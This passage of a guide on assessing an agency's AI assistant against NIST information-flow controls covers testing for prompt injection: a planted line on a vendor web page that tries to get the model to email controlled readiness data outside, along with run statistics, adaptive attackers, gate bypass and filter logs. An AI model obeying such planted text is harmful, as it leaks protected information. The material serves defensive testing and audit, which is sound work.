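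The test can start from the recorded point without missing any effect of W, because the model wrote its earlier requests before W was in the window. If the tester keeps the later inventory output T fixed, the comparison isolates W's direct effect but misses any effect W has by changing the inventory query. To measure the total effect, the simulated inventory has to respond to the model's queries in each run.

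In a hypothetical test, the model proposes an outside email in 3 of 300 runs with the honest page and 9 of 300 with the planted line. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent interval of −0.2 to 4.2 points, so the planted line may have tripled the rate or had no effect. If the true rates were 1 and 3 percent, the tester would need about 770 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A few dozen runs of each would be enough if the planted line raised the rate to 30 percent.

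A difference in proposals shows that information flows from W to the model's requests, but the difference alone does not violate the policy. The gate refuses all email from a window that contains W, so no email should leave in either version. Paired runs can also reveal effects that do not appear in the gate's log. For example, a page might make the assistant skip checking the inventory, and the gate would then have no call to log.

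### What 300 clean runs can establish

Suppose instead that the tester runs the assistant 300 times with a planted line and the model never proposes a forbidden email. If each run has the same chance p of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

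When there are many runs, 3 divided by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. The next table applies the bound to an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound | Average daily failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

Even after 300 clean runs, a system could fail about 100 times a day if all 10,000 daily requests contained a planted line like those in the test. If only one request in 1,000 did, the same failure rate would produce about one failure every ten days. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent.

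The runs also have to be independent. A tester might write 30 attacks and run each ten times. If an attack's wording entirely determined whether it worked, these 300 runs would amount to only 30 observations, and the upper bound would be 9.5 percent.

### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who adapts breaks another assumption behind the bound, which is that future attacks resemble the tested ones. Let Q(a) be the share of test runs that use attack text a, and p(a) the chance that this text succeeds. The test puts an upper bound on the average,

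Σ Q(a) p(a),

but an attacker is free to use only the text with the highest p(a) that they can find.

Suppose the planted line has 1,000 plausible wordings, one of which always works while the others never do. The average failure rate is 0.1 percent. A tester who picks a wording at random for each of 300 runs has a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who finds the working one succeeds every time. Automated attackers, such as the one in *Climbing the Hill*, make that search much easier.

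Penetration testing addresses this more directly. *800-53a* describes testers simulating a particular class of attacker and trying to get around the system's protections. The test plan has to define the environment, attack surface, attacker's profile and objectives, level of effort, and rules of engagement. For the officer's assistant, the testers might control the vendor's page and supplier descriptions, know the system prompt, and have ten working days to get an invented readiness figure to an outside address.

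The test estimates how much effort an attack takes. If the testers fail, the agency learns that ten days were not enough for them, but it does not get a failure rate that applies to every attacker. According to the notes, penetration testing is a way to understand a system and find its weaknesses, and should not be viewed as a way to verify security features.

The 20 gate tests do not have this problem because the gate's decision does not depend on the wording of W. An attacker would have to bypass the gate or get hostile text labeled as trusted, so the penetration testers should spend some of their time looking for ways to do either.

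### What an AgentDojo score measures

Vendors may offer a benchmark score as evidence. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, places an agent in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It measures three things:

- how many user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- how many it completes under attack without also carrying out the attacker's goal
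- how often the attacker's goal succeeds

Code determines the outcomes, for instance by checking whether the simulated bank records show a payment to the attacker. Several of the studies above used the version with 949 attacked runs, which pairs each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment.

Those 949 runs involve only 35 attacker goals. With no successful attacks, the simple formula gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent. If the goal alone determined whether an attack worked, there would be 35 independent observations, and the bound would be about 8 percent. The true figure for similar attacks probably lies between the two, and neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts.

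An assessor cannot use such a score as an AC-4 finding for the officer's assistant, because the benchmark has different tools and data and does not contain the agency's flow policy. Even a perfect score would not show whether code that the model runs can reach the real mail password.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt similarly distinguish between types of evidence. A model benchmark tests resistance to a fixed set of attacks, but it cannot show that a system allows only authorized actions however the model behaves. An audit of the policy can check whether the rules match what the organization intended, but not whether the records of who influenced an action are complete.

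AgentDojo is more useful as test software. The agency could use it to build an environment with the officer's tools, an invented readiness report and the agency's own attacker goals, then run its complete assistant there with the gate turned on. The results would be evidence about the agency's own system, subject to the statistical limits above.

### Filter logs under AC-4(26)

If the agency also filters web pages, AC-4(26) requires the system to "record and audit content filtering actions and results" for transfers between security domains, which would include the assistant fetching W. According to NIST's discussion, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(26) Audit Filtering Actions*, the system records actions and results for individual messages to ensure that it applied the correct filters, so daily totals would not be enough.

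A useful entry for W would contain:

- the page's address and a fingerprint of its text
- the name and version of each filter
- each filter's result, and whether the filter finished
- the action taken, such as passing, stripping or quarantining the page
- a fingerprint of the text that entered the window

The assessor can submit a clean page, a page with a known injection, a page with the same injection encoded, an oversized page and a page that makes the filter time out. Each should produce a correct log entry. The assessor should then compare the entries with the assembled prompts. If an entry records that a filter removed the injection but the injection is still in the prompt, either the filter or the log is wrong.

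An assessor can also compare the number of outside texts that entered context windows with the number of filter log entries. A text without an entry may have arrived by an unfiltered route. An entry marked "passed" is weak evidence that a page was harmless, since detectors miss some injections. The tool-call gate's decisions are not content filtering, so the agency has to arrange to log them separately under its general audit rules.

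### Evidence that a model provider holds

Many agencies will use a model that runs on another company's computers. Each call then sends the whole window, including D, to the provider. This is a flow of controlled information out of the agency, and the agency's first sample rule would forbid it unless the policy listed the provider as an authorized destination. A test that covers only emails would miss this flow.

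The agency may inherit some controls from the provider, such as the isolation of one customer's sessions from another's. According to *800-53a*, the system owner does not have to reassess inherited controls, but the assessor verifies that the system actually uses them. The assessor should therefore check that the assistant sends its requests to the service the government authorized, not to a different service from the same company.

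A provider's FedRAMP authorization is useful evidence only for the controls it covers. According to FedRAMP's reference, none of its baselines include AC-4(26), so the authorization alone does not show that the provider keeps the filter logs this control requires. The agency should ask for those logs in the contract, especially if the provider's own filters can block or change text before it reaches the model. The contract should also cover how long the provider keeps prompts and who can read them.

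Who produced the evidence also matters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, updated its manual for auditing their information systems in June 2026. The update clarified its requirement that auditors who use other people's work have evidence of those people's qualifications and independence (GAO, 2026). A provider's report on its own attack tests would not meet a standard of independence, though an assessor could use it to find attacks to try.

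The missing evidence matters less if the gate enforces the policy, because the assessor can test the gate without knowing how the provider trained the model. If the agency instead relies on the model to refuse forbidden requests, the assessor has only black-box tests and the provider's assurances, so "other than satisfied" would usually be the more defensible finding.

### Retesting after a change

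After an agency authorizes a system, *800-53a* calls for reassessment to focus on the controls that a change may have affected. Reassessing a language-model assistant does not have to mean repeating every test.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Paired runs, attack tests, and whether the gate still parses the model's requests correctly |
| New system prompt | Paired runs and attack tests |
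| New tool | Four new gate cases, label tracing for its output, description and errors, and attack tests that include it |
| New retrieval or memory software | Label tracing and tests of the sequences that use it |
| New gate code or flow policy | All gate cases, bypass tests and any affected label tests |

The 300 clean runs with an old model do not give an upper bound for the new one. A small wording change in the system prompt may also affect the model's behavior, so the agency should record the exact prompt and model version with every result.

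A provider might change its model or filters without changing the name of the service. The agency could run a small fixed set of tests each day to detect large changes. But with 20 runs a day, it would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no failures on a given day even if the failure rate had risen to 5 percent.

### Two specimen policies

An untestable policy for the officer's assistant might read:

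> The AI assistant shall handle sensitive information appropriately and prevent unauthorized information flows.

It identifies no source or destination, and "appropriately" gives the assessor no expected result. The most that the proxy test above could support is a finding like this:

> Policy definition is rated "other than satisfied" because the policy does not identify which flows the agency allows. Enforcement is also rated "other than satisfied" because, although the web proxy blocked the tested site, the assessor could not determine which flows the assistant should allow or refuse.

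A testable policy needs more detail, but it can still fit on a page:

An assessor can test the system against the following rules. A flow exists when information from a source can affect a tool call or an on-screen answer. Readiness reports are controlled, text from public web pages is untrusted, and unlabeled text is both. The context window, and anything the model writes from it, takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity of any text in the window. Controlled information may go only to the officer's screen, agency colleagues, the inventory tool and the authorized model service. When the window is untrusted, the assistant may not send email, and its answers must appear with their sources. The gate must check and log every tool call and on-screen answer, and it must refuse any call whose label it cannot read.

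These rules produce all 20 decisions in the table. If the tests all succeeded, the assessor could write:

> The policy definition requirement is satisfied, and the enforcement requirement is satisfied for the recorded versions of the policy, gate and label software. All 20 decisions matched the policy. Each source the assessor traced had the correct label, and no tested route bypassed the gate.

This finding would depend on the labels, not on whether the model obeys the planted line. If a web server's error message had entered the window labeled as trusted text, the assessor would have to find enforcement "other than satisfied" even if all 20 gate decisions were correct.
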